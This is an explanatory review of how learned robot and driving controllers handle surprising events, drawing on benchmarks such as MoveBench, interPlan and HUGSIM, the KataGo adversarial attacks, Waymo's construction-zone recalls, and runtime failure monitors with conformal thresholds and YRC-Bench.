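In MoveBench, a benchmark from *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026), a robot arm has to pick up one household object from a table in each run. The object may stand still, move steadily, accelerate, change direction at random, stop and start, or jump to a new position twice. The simulator freezes while the model computes, so inference latency cannot cause failures.

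The table shows π0.5's success rate over 100 trials per condition, with and without a correction for the object's motion.

| Motion of the object | π0.5 | With motion correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Steady, 1–2 cm/s | 85% | 88% |
| Steady, 2–4 cm/s | 78% | 86% |
| Steady, 4–8 cm/s | 34% | 70% |
| Strongest acceleration | 29% | 65% |
| Random changes of direction at 5 cm/s | 54% | 74% |
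| Stop and go | 48% | 66% |
| Two sudden jumps | 60% | 53% |

Unpredictable motion was not always harder than fast, steady motion. An object that keeps changing direction may be easier to reach because it stays in roughly the same area.

*Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* argues that the type of motion matters more than its speed, because accelerating objects caused the steepest losses. But even in the easiest accelerating condition, an object reaches 6 to 9 cm/s after two seconds, about as fast as in the hardest steady condition.

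The correction uses the object's velocity to adjust each planned movement. If the plan moves the gripper a distance d per step and the object moves a distance v per step at an angle θ to that movement, the gripper's speed is multiplied by

1 + v cos θ / d

For example, if the gripper would move 1 cm per step towards an object that is moving directly away at 0.5 cm per step, the correction speeds it up to 1.5 cm per step. A separate adjustment shifts the gripper to follow sideways motion. The large gains support the view that these models lack usable information about motion, since a single image does not show an object's velocity. In these tests, however, the simulator supplied the velocity, which a real robot would have to estimate.

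DynamicVLA scored 44.9% across all ten MoveBench conditions, compared with 56.9% for the slower π0.5. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* takes this as evidence that latency is not the only bottleneck. That conclusion is sound, but this comparison supports it only weakly, because the simulator freezes during computation, so a faster model gains no advantage from its speed. The better evidence is that π0.5 often failed with fast objects even though computation took no simulated time.

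The models had trained on examples of every kind of motion in MoveBench, so the benchmark does not test unfamiliar kinds. The jumps are surprising only because the model cannot predict when they will happen or where the object will land. Velocity helps little in predicting these jumps, and the correction changed the four tested models' success rates in this condition by −7 to +9 percentage points.

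## Whether the weakness is specific to end-to-end learning

The braking and moving-target tests used only learned controllers, so the poor scores can't show that another kind of controller would have coped. A fair test of the generality claim would give end-to-end, modular, rule-based and human drivers the same unfamiliar events, with none of them prepared for those events. It would also test each driver on matched familiar events, as Fail2Drive does. If the generality claim is right, scores should drop more from familiar to unfamiliar events for end-to-end controllers than for the other drivers.

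Preparation is the hardest condition to control. Fail2Drive's rule-based reference driver lost almost no performance on the altered routes, but its developers had extended it to solve them. Developers also prepare learned models by choosing their training data. Human drivers are even harder to classify, because someone who has never seen a playground slide in the road still has decades of experience with solid objects.

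### Rule-based and learned planners on rare events

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) came fairly close to such a test with the interPlan benchmark in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* They took traffic scenes from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator based on recorded drives, and added obstacles, pedestrians, traffic or a new destination. The 80 scenes are split evenly among eight types. In five types, the car has to get past a construction zone, an accident or a parked car, or react to pedestrians who step out at a bus stop. The other three require lane changes in light, medium or dense traffic. The learned planners had trained only on ordinary nuPlan scenes, and nobody had tuned the rule-based ones for the new scenes.

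A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind the obstacle. The last column of the table averages the five types that don't require a lane change to reach the destination.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes | interPlan | interPlan without lane-change scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 42 | 30 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 31 | 13 |
| IDM+MOBIL | Rule-based | 75 | 31 | 17 |
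| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 23 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 18 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 10 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 0 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 0 |

The rule-based planners did better overall, but much of their lead comes from the lane-change scenes. PDM-Closed and IDM cannot change lanes, so they never reached the goal lane, but they still scored about 61 in those scenes because they stayed in their own lane and hit nothing. Without those scenes, two learned planners beat the two simpler rule-based ones. One of these learned planners, PDM-Open, ignores surrounding vehicles, and it passed a parked car only because it failed to follow a curve.

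Every rule-based planner scored zero at the accident sites. DTPP was the only planner of either kind to get past any of them, and it scored 18. In the pedestrian scenes, PDM-Closed scored 48 and the simpler IDM scored 66. PDM-Closed did worse because it looks only two seconds ahead when it compares possible speeds. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within those two seconds. So rule-based planners can also fail when an event leaves little time, though in PDM-Closed's case an engineer can trace the failure to the two-second limit.

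The benchmark does not settle whether the weakness is specific to end-to-end learning. All eight planners receive object positions and a map instead of camera images, so none is a fully end-to-end controller. The ordinary scenes are also not matched to the rare ones, and Hallgarten and colleagues added two terms to the scoring formula for interPlan.

A later result shows how much preparation matters. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule-based planner, RAD, to remove specific limitations of PDM-Closed. RAD searches for a new route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes (including oncoming ones), and relaxes the rules on driving direction and drivable area when it detects a blockage. On interPlan, RAD scored 72, their learned planner, LAD, scored 40, and a combination of the two scored 74.

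RAD's engineers achieved the 30-point gain over PDM-Closed knowing which situations had defeated that planner. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenes labelled hard only require better lane changing. Their reading of the benchmark is fair, but it also means the scenes no longer surprise RAD's developers. RAD also isn't purely hand-written, since some of its candidate paths come from a library that software extracted from human driving.

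### Different training within the end-to-end family

If end-to-end learning itself were the problem, changing the training method should make little difference. Most of the driving models in earlier sections learned mainly by imitation. In self-play, one policy controls every car in a simulation and learns from rewards, so it encounters collisions and near-misses that are rare in human driving logs.

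In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without human driving data. The policy beat earlier methods on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. But it receives the positions of roads and vehicles directly, so it never has to recognise anything in an image.

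Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, extended this approach to camera input. They first trained a similar self-play policy over more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres. Each simulated car received its own random reward weights, including a collision penalty that could be close to zero, so some drove recklessly. They then froze the part of the policy that chooses actions and trained an image encoder to feed it. The training target for each camera frame was what the self-play policy would have done in that scene, rather than what the human driver did. This second stage used 1.83 million frames, or about 51 hours of driving.

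Xiong and colleagues tested the result on 88 scenes in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator. Its HD-Score combines distance completed, safety and comfort, with a maximum of 1. In the table, UniAD, LTF and ECO are imitation-trained models, and ECO also smooths its planned paths with an optimiser. The teacher is the original self-play policy, which receives the true scene instead of images.

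| Scenes | UniAD | LTF | ECO | TerraTransfer | Self-play teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.367 | 0.634 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.780 |
| Medium | 0.198 | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.497 |
| Hard | 0.249 | 0.289 | 0.405 | 0.560 | 0.639 |
| Extreme | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.255 | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| All 88 | 0.224 | 0.360 | 0.452 | 0.490 | 0.520 |

Training clearly matters. TerraTransfer and ECO score almost the same on the easy scenes, but TerraTransfer scores much higher on the hard ones. In the extreme scenes, where other vehicles may deliberately ram the car, ECO scores higher. TerraTransfer's score there is 80% below its score on the easy scenes, and ECO's is 67% below its own.

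Poor perception explains little of that collapse, because the teacher also fell to 0.185 with perfect information about the scene. Xiong and colleagues say TerraTransfer scored low because it drives cautiously, avoiding danger but often failing to finish the route. Some of the attacking vehicles drive through other cars, which cannot happen on a real road. The extreme scores are therefore weak evidence about real hostile traffic, though they do show that self-play leaves gaps of its own. Xiong and colleagues name other gaps, including brake lights and hand signals, which the simulated cars could not display.

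Another approach keeps the original model and corrects its plans. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this in three steps:

1. They rotated, stretched and disturbed a model's planned paths in HUGSIM, recorded what happened, and kept the better outcomes.
2. They trained an adapter to turn the model's original path into several improved candidates.
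3. They trained a second network to estimate the long-term result of each candidate, and the car follows the best one.

On 70 scenes from the training domain, UniAD's HD-Score rose from 19.4 to 66.4 out of 100, VAD's from 31.9 to 67.0, and LTF's from 46.7 to 60.0. Much of the gain came from completing more of each route. LTF's route completion rose from 65.2 to 93.1, while its score for avoiding collisions fell slightly, from 71.3 to 70.8. A new model trained on the same simulated data to imitate safe behaviour scored only 33.6, so the extra data alone does not explain the improvement.

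Lin and colleagues also report improvements in unseen scenes and in ten safety-critical scenes, where added vehicles challenge the car. They left the original networks unchanged, so their results suggest that a weak end-to-end model can be improved without altering its network. But the 47-point gain for UniAD comes from familiar scenes, so it is little evidence of how well the system handles unexpected situations.

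### High speed on a familiar track

Speed and surprise are easier to study separately in drone racing than in driving. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced a drone called Swift against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Swift learned to fly in simulation, and the team corrected the simulator with data from real flights on the same track.

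The human pilots coped better with disruption. They could finish after a crash if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had not been trained to recover from one. Swift's vision system also relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The later MonoRace drone had a similar limitation, as it could not avoid other drones.

Like MonoRace, Swift combines learned networks with conventional state estimation, so neither is purely end-to-end. Their weak points were events the developers had left out of training, not the short reaction times.

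### Surprise in a slow game

A Go program, by contrast, can compute for many seconds and always receives the exact position of every stone. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to find mistakes in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level.

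The opponent plays ordinary Go badly. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones around one of the opponent's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. People can learn the trick and use it to win without computer help, and it also works against other strong programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on positions from the attack, alternated between training attackers and defenders, and replaced the network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

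This is strong evidence that learned systems can have serious gaps even without time pressure, noisy sensors or mistakes copied from humans. It is weaker evidence about how often such gaps matter, because ordinary drivers do not search for a car's worst weakness. It is also evidence against blaming end-to-end learning in particular, because KataGo combines a learned network with a hand-written search procedure, and the search did not prevent the failure. KataGo learned by self-play, which seldom produces positions that two copies of the same player would avoid.

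### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a driverless Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. A passenger told CBS News that one car had sped up despite construction signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

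Waymo stopped freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. In its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the defect may have arisen because the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. The first is a perception failure, but the second can happen even when the system recognises the cones correctly.

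Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. According to the amended report NHTSA received in July, the software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote assistants could do more to help a car that had already entered a zone, which may get the car out safely but does not prevent the entry.

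The closed-lane entries resumed in the autumn. The November recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three came three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these entries. On 6 November another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

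California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that a department spokesperson called the cars an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News adds that the department considered the May fixes and an earlier restriction insufficient. To lift the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. As of 30 November, its only remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

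Two other Waymo recalls follow a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's warning lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Most of the school-bus violations under investigation in November 2026 happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

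In June, the safety researcher Koopman criticised Waymo in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* for continuing to operate after each quick fix, when further incidents kept following. He argues that temporary limits on where cars may drive are hard to enforce because nobody can track every hazard in real time. The entries on 9 November support this argument. He also asks whether the repeated failures are a drawback of Waymo's switch to end-to-end learning, but does not claim to know the answer.

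### The crash record and Waymo's architecture

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. The company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

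This record is consistent with the ban. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, even if it passes close to a road crew. Freeway closures are also a small part of all driving, so a system could handle them badly and still have few crashes overall. The record is the only evidence in this section that compares a deployed system with human drivers on a large scale. But it covers the whole service, including remote assistance and limits on where the cars may go, so it can't isolate the learned controller. It also doesn't show how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

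Waymo has published only an outline of the system that drives its cars. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts train together, with learning signals passing from the planned path back to the sensor processing. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate onboard layer checks the planned paths. This system is end-to-end under a broad definition, but a narrow definition would class it as a hybrid because of the separate checking layer. EMMA, which Waymo presented in 2024, is more purely end-to-end but was a research project.

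The recall report does not identify which part of the system failed. The wrong priorities could have come from a learned planner, from hand-set weights, or from a checking layer that let a bad path through. A rule-based planner could make the same mistake. RAD, for example, is designed to relax its rules about where it may drive when the way ahead is blocked, which helps it get past a parked van but is dangerous beside a row of cones. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so there is no useful earlier record for comparison. Blaming end-to-end learning would require evidence that an older or more modular Waymo system handled the same closures better.

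Official findings on Tesla would be more direct evidence, since Tesla describes its Full Self-Driving software as an end-to-end neural network. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and entered opposing lanes. It opened another into Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi, one day after the launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Opening an investigation does not establish that there is a defect or what caused it. Each reported violation in a car that its owner supervises also involves a driver who did not step in.

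### The case for a general weakness

The best argument that the weakness is general is that training reduces errors in the situations it samples but does not ensure that a model behaves well in others. Imitation leaves out recoveries and emergencies. Self-play adds many of these but leaves out opponents unlike the policy itself. Filling one gap may leave another nearby, as the new attacks on KataGo show. Real roads keep producing new combinations of signs, vehicles and people, so more data would make surprises rarer without teaching the model how to handle those that remain.

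This argument is persuasive about learning from examples, but it isn't specific to end-to-end controllers. KataGo and the planner PlanT 2.0 both had severe gaps, although neither had to interpret camera images. The argument also applies to people who write rules. PDM-Closed's developers left out lane changes, and the planner failed at every accident site. The interPlan benchmark mostly compares how well two groups of developers covered situations that neither had in mind.

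### The case against

The argument against blaming end-to-end learning is that some models improved greatly without a change to their basic design. After further training, ReCogDrive braked for many hazards and SimLingo stopped at most blocked roads, and an adapter more than tripled UniAD's score. If the end-to-end design caused the failures, these changes should not have helped so much. On this view, developers have mostly trained and tested their models on the wrong situations.

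However, in each of these repairs, researchers already knew roughly what was missing, so large gains don't show that a model has few undiscovered gaps. The improved SimLingo still failed in most runs with a wall across the road.

Learned and rule-based planners also differ in a practical way that average scores don't show. A rule that rejects any path through an occupied space, like those in AutoAgent0, needs no training example of a fallen sofa. Engineers can train a learned planner on more examples and test it on more cases, but they have no comparable way to confirm that it has learned to avoid every object. The rule still works only if the perception system detects that the space is occupied. If that system misses the sofa, the car hits it with either planner.

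## How a controller decides when to ask for help

Learned and hand-written controllers both have gaps that their developers have not found, so many systems add a monitor that looks for signs of trouble while the controller runs. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system can stop, try a recovery movement or ask a person for help.

Most monitors reduce this decision to one comparison. At each time t, the monitor computes a warning score s(t) from the controller's recent observations and planned actions. It raises an alarm if

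s(t) > δ

where δ is a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the detection time as the first moment at which the score exceeds the threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures and catches them sooner, but it also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded.

### What the warning scores measure

One common score is the disagreement among several models. Engineers train the models on the same demonstrations, give them the same observation, and measure how far apart their actions are. If three driving models output steering angles of 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the score is low. If they output −10, 2 and 15 degrees, it is high, which suggests that the training data did not make the correct action clear. But models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut. If all three have learned to keep following the lane, they may all steer into a wall, and the score will stay low because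 their actions are similar.

Running several large models also takes a lot of compute, so some monitors draw many action chunks from one model instead. These chunks can vary widely even when nothing is wrong, because a robot may be equally able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure entropy rather than variance. Entropy stays fairly low when the sampled actions form two tight clusters and rises when they scatter.

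Other monitors measure how far an observation is from the training data. They usually compare the model's internal features, which are the numbers it computes from the camera images, rather than the images themselves. For a single feature x, a standard measure is

(x − μ)² / σ²

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a new value of 16 gives 6² / 2² = 9. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a version for many features at once, called the Mahalanobis distance. This score stays low if the scene looks ordinary but the model chooses the wrong action. It can also rise when nothing is wrong, for example because an unfamiliar object is standing harmlessly beside the road.

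VLA-FAIL combines this distance with a score for inconsistency between successive plans. A robot often replans before it finishes its current action chunk, so the old and new chunks overlap in time. If the old chunk puts the gripper at 30 cm half a second from now and the new one puts it at 22 cm, they differ by 8 cm. The score divides these differences by how far the gripper is planned to move, because a mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. It also averages them over time, because a single change of plan may be sensible.

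A robot produces no mismatch if it steadily carries out the wrong instruction, or if it stops and keeps planning to stand still. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their distance score can miss these failures too. Real-time chunking, which pulls each new plan towards the old one, could make inconsistency even harder to detect.

Unlike these scores, a learned failure predictor requires examples of failure. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the internal features of a VLA model into a small network, which outputs a failure score. The network learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, so it can pick up signs that engineers would not think to measure. However, it may not react to a kind of failure that is missing from those runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives an example from a real robot's task with cups. The best monitor caught all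 six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, because those four ended before reaching any state that the monitor had learned.

Checking whether a robot is making progress can catch some consistent mistakes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a score of how erratic the robot's plans are with a vision-language model that judges its progress. But Römer and colleagues consider such models too slow to predict failures early.

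### Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit how often a rule goes wrong. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's next step and leaves the movements to other software. It decides whether to ask for help as follows:

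1. The language model receives an instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. KnowNo discards the options whose confidence is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

To find the threshold, engineers collect N situations in which they know the correct option. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high number means the model did badly. They sort these numbers from lowest to highest and call the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, q, where ε is the error rate they will accept. KnowNo then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

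Suppose there are nine past situations, with the sorted numbers 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, and the accepted error rate is 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth number, 0.60, and the threshold is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal one 0.42, both are above the threshold and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.85, only that bowl is above the threshold and the robot goes ahead.

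The method works because a new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. There is therefore at least an 80% chance that its number is no higher than the eighth of the original nine, and whenever that happens, KnowNo keeps the correct option. This probability holds even if the model's confidences are poor. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained, KnowNo still met its target of 85% correct plans by asking for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

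Ren and colleagues calibrated with 400 situations and made the threshold slightly stricter so that the target error rate would hold for 99% of calibration sets, not just on average. For tasks with several steps, they scored each run by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, a real robot arm succeeded in 74% of runs and asked for help in 92%. Without help, it succeeded in 38%.

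The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, and it covers the robot's choice of plan but not its movements. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

### Why the guarantee weakens in unfamiliar situations

The ranking argument fails if the new situation does not come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose the robot in the example moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar containers, where the model's confidence in the correct option is below 0.40 half the time. KnowNo then discards the correct option in 50% of situations, although its stated error rate is 20%. A wrong option with a confidence of 0.90 may be the only one left, in which case the robot acts on it without asking.

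Even without such a change, the 20% is an average over all situations. A robot could get most rare requests wrong and still meet its target by handling common ones almost perfectly. This limitation is serious for unexpected events because they are rare and unlike the calibration data.

Failure monitors usually apply conformal prediction to successful runs, which limits how often they interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Römer and colleagues point out that this does not limit how many failures the monitors miss.

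The limit on false alarms can also fail in new conditions. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. They changed the conditions, for instance by crumpling the towel beforehand or using a green one. With thresholds set in the familiar conditions, some monitors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that these successes were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. They recalibrated the monitors on successful runs from the changed setting, but no such runs are available for an event that has not happened yet.

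### Detection accuracy, false alarms and warning time

Researchers measure failure detection in several ways. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of failures that the monitor flags and the percentage of successes that it does not flag.

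| Monitor | Test | Detection | False alarms | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Unseen tasks in simulation | AUROC 0.78 | Depends on the chosen threshold | Early in many runs |
| FAIL-Detect, from Xu and colleagues | Simulated and real robots | Balanced accuracy about 76% and 74% | Vary by score and setting | On average, before a successful run would end |
| FIPER, from Römer and colleagues | Three simulated and two real tasks | Catches 91% of failures | 35% of successes | On average, 30% of the way through the time limit |
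| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | Real robot, stove task | Catches 8 of 11 failures | 1 of 8 successes | Median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt |

The tests differ too much to rank the monitors. The FAIL-Detect figures average the best result in each setting, so an engineer who has to pick one score in advance should expect worse results. The stove result comes from 19 attempts, and its AUROC of 0.84 has a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00.

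FIPER's results depend heavily on its alarm rule. It raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are scattered. If either sign alone triggered an alarm at the same thresholds, FIPER would catch every failure but interrupt 95% of successes. A more cautious threshold cuts false alarms from 35% to 16%, but it catches only 72% of failures, and the alarm comes 47% of the way through the time limit. The proven limit on false alarms applies to this cautious threshold, not the one that produced the 91% result.

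A monitor also has to run quickly. Xu and colleagues found that an existing method, which compares 256 sampled plans, took 1.45 seconds per step, while their own best score took about 0.04 seconds. SAFE adds less than a millisecond, and VLA-FAIL adds one to three milliseconds.

VLA-FAIL also scores accuracy and timing together. For each threshold, Seligmann and colleagues calculate how far through a failed run the alarm comes, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. They then combine these times with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector therefore scores low if it raises an alarm at the start of every run, or if it judges every run correctly but only at the end.

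### Correct alarms that come too late

An early alarm in this sense can still be too late to help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot every few steps, then restored each state several times to check whether the attempt could still succeed. They tried both letting the controller continue and first running a short scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, lets go of the object if necessary and pulls back. They counted a moment as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least 50%.

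OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, failed 66 times on altered LIBERO tasks. In only 14 of these failures was there a moment when the controller could still have recovered by continuing. With both responses available, there was such a moment in 34, and the last one came at a median of step 64 out of 220. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the gripper has been still for too long, caught 88% of the failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average, well after that median.

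The monitor only partly explains why the alarms came too late. Alarms at random times would also have come too late for about 73% of the recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often disappears early.

Standard accuracy measures can hide the problem. Every failure in this study lasted until the 220-step limit, so a step counter alone would separate failures from successes perfectly. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that the stalled-gripper monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 over the early part.

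If every alarm makes the robot reset and start again, the robot would finish its work sooner without the monitor, because false alarms waste more time than late alarms save. About 14 of 100 attempts fail. The monitor catches 12 of these and saves 87 steps each time, for a total of about 1.1 resets' worth of time under the study's assumptions. It also interrupts about 6 of the 86 attempts that would have succeeded. Each of these interruptions adds about 1.24 resets' worth of time, including the new attempt, for a total of 7.8.

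This monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% to break even, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. None of the real monitors clearly reduced costs for the two stronger controllers. One monitor slightly reduced costs for a weakened controller that failed in 34% of runs.

These calculations include only lost time. If a failure could injure someone, catching it would justify many more false alarms, but the alarm would still have to come early enough for a person to act. A car at 30 km/h that is one second from a stationary obstacle already has to brake at about 4 m/s² to stop in time, so an alarm at that moment leaves a person almost no time to react.

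The same caution applies to the two-second warning in the stove task. The two seconds are the time between the warning and the operator giving up on the attempt, which may have been impossible to save by then.

### Learning when to hand over and when to take back

An alarm signals when to hand over control. In a longer task, the system also has to decide when the controller should take it back. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control", a benchmark that tests both decisions.

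At each step, a coordination policy chooses whether the controller or an expert acts. The policy can use the current observation and the controller's internal features and action probabilities, but not the expert's decision process. The controller has never worked with the expert, and the policy has to learn when help is worthwhile from training tasks that the controller has already mastered and needs hardly any help with. The test tasks are harder or less familiar, such as an 8 × 8 maze instead of a 5 × 5 one.

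The reward is the normal task reward R, minus a charge for each step on which the expert acts:

- R if the controller acts
- R − αm if the expert acts

Here m is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the size of the penalty for help. If α = 1 and the expert does everything, the penalties cancel the rewards on average, so the score is about zero.

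In a hypothetical video game, the expert playing alone earns 10 points in 50 steps on average, so m = 0.2. With α = 0.4, each expert step subtracts αm = 0.08 points from the score. In one episode, the controller plays the first 20 steps, reaches an unfamiliar gap and yields to the expert. The expert plays for 15 steps, then the controller takes over again and finishes at step 60 with 8 points. The score is 8 − 15 × 0.08 = 6.8. If the expert had kept control until step 60 and the points were the same, it would have played 40 steps and the score would have been 4.8.

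The right charge varies by use, since a surgeon's time costs more than a computer's. YRC-Bench therefore plots the average score against α and measures the area under the curve. The table continues the example, assuming that each strategy behaves the same at every charge and that the controller alone earns 4 points.

| Strategy | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.4 | Score at α = 1 | Area from 0 to 1 |
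|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared control | 8 | 6.8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Expert throughout | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The expert is the best choice when there is no penalty for asking for help, but shared control has the largest area under the curve. In the real benchmark, Danesh and colleagues estimated this area from six penalty levels, with 1,600 episodes at each.

They also needed a way to choose between candidate policies before the expert was available. They tested the candidates on the training tasks, with a less thoroughly trained copy of the controller in the controller's role and the fully trained controller in the expert's. This requires estimating how badly the controller will do on the test tasks. They left out environments where they could not make a suitably weak copy.

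### What more than 2,600 policies showed

Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 coordination policies, using 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. Some methods asked for help when the controller's action probabilities suggested low confidence. Others used Deep SVDD, which measures how far an observation is from familiar ones.

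No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The simple confidence scores clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten.

To estimate what was achievable, Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train other policies on the test tasks, with the expert present. A real entry would not be allowed to do this, but the results provide a practical upper reference. The ordinary methods came close to it in three environments and fell well short in many others. In a box-packing task, the best ordinary method scored 0.73, while the weakest reference policy scored 0.83. In the other four robot-arm tasks, the reference policies were at least 21% to 40% better.

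The rehearsal was not the main cause of this gap. Choosing between the same candidates with perfect knowledge of their test scores helped little in most environments, while better candidates gave large gains in ten. Danesh and colleagues conclude that comparing one score with one threshold is too simple a rule for many tasks.

In 15 environments, the reference policies also did better when their inputs included the raw observation than when they had only the controller's internal features or action probabilities. This suggests that a controller trained only to act alone does not develop an easily readable signal of when it needs help. SAFE found useful failure signals inside VLA models, but those models are much larger, and its predictor learned from labelled failures.

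### What simulated experts leave out

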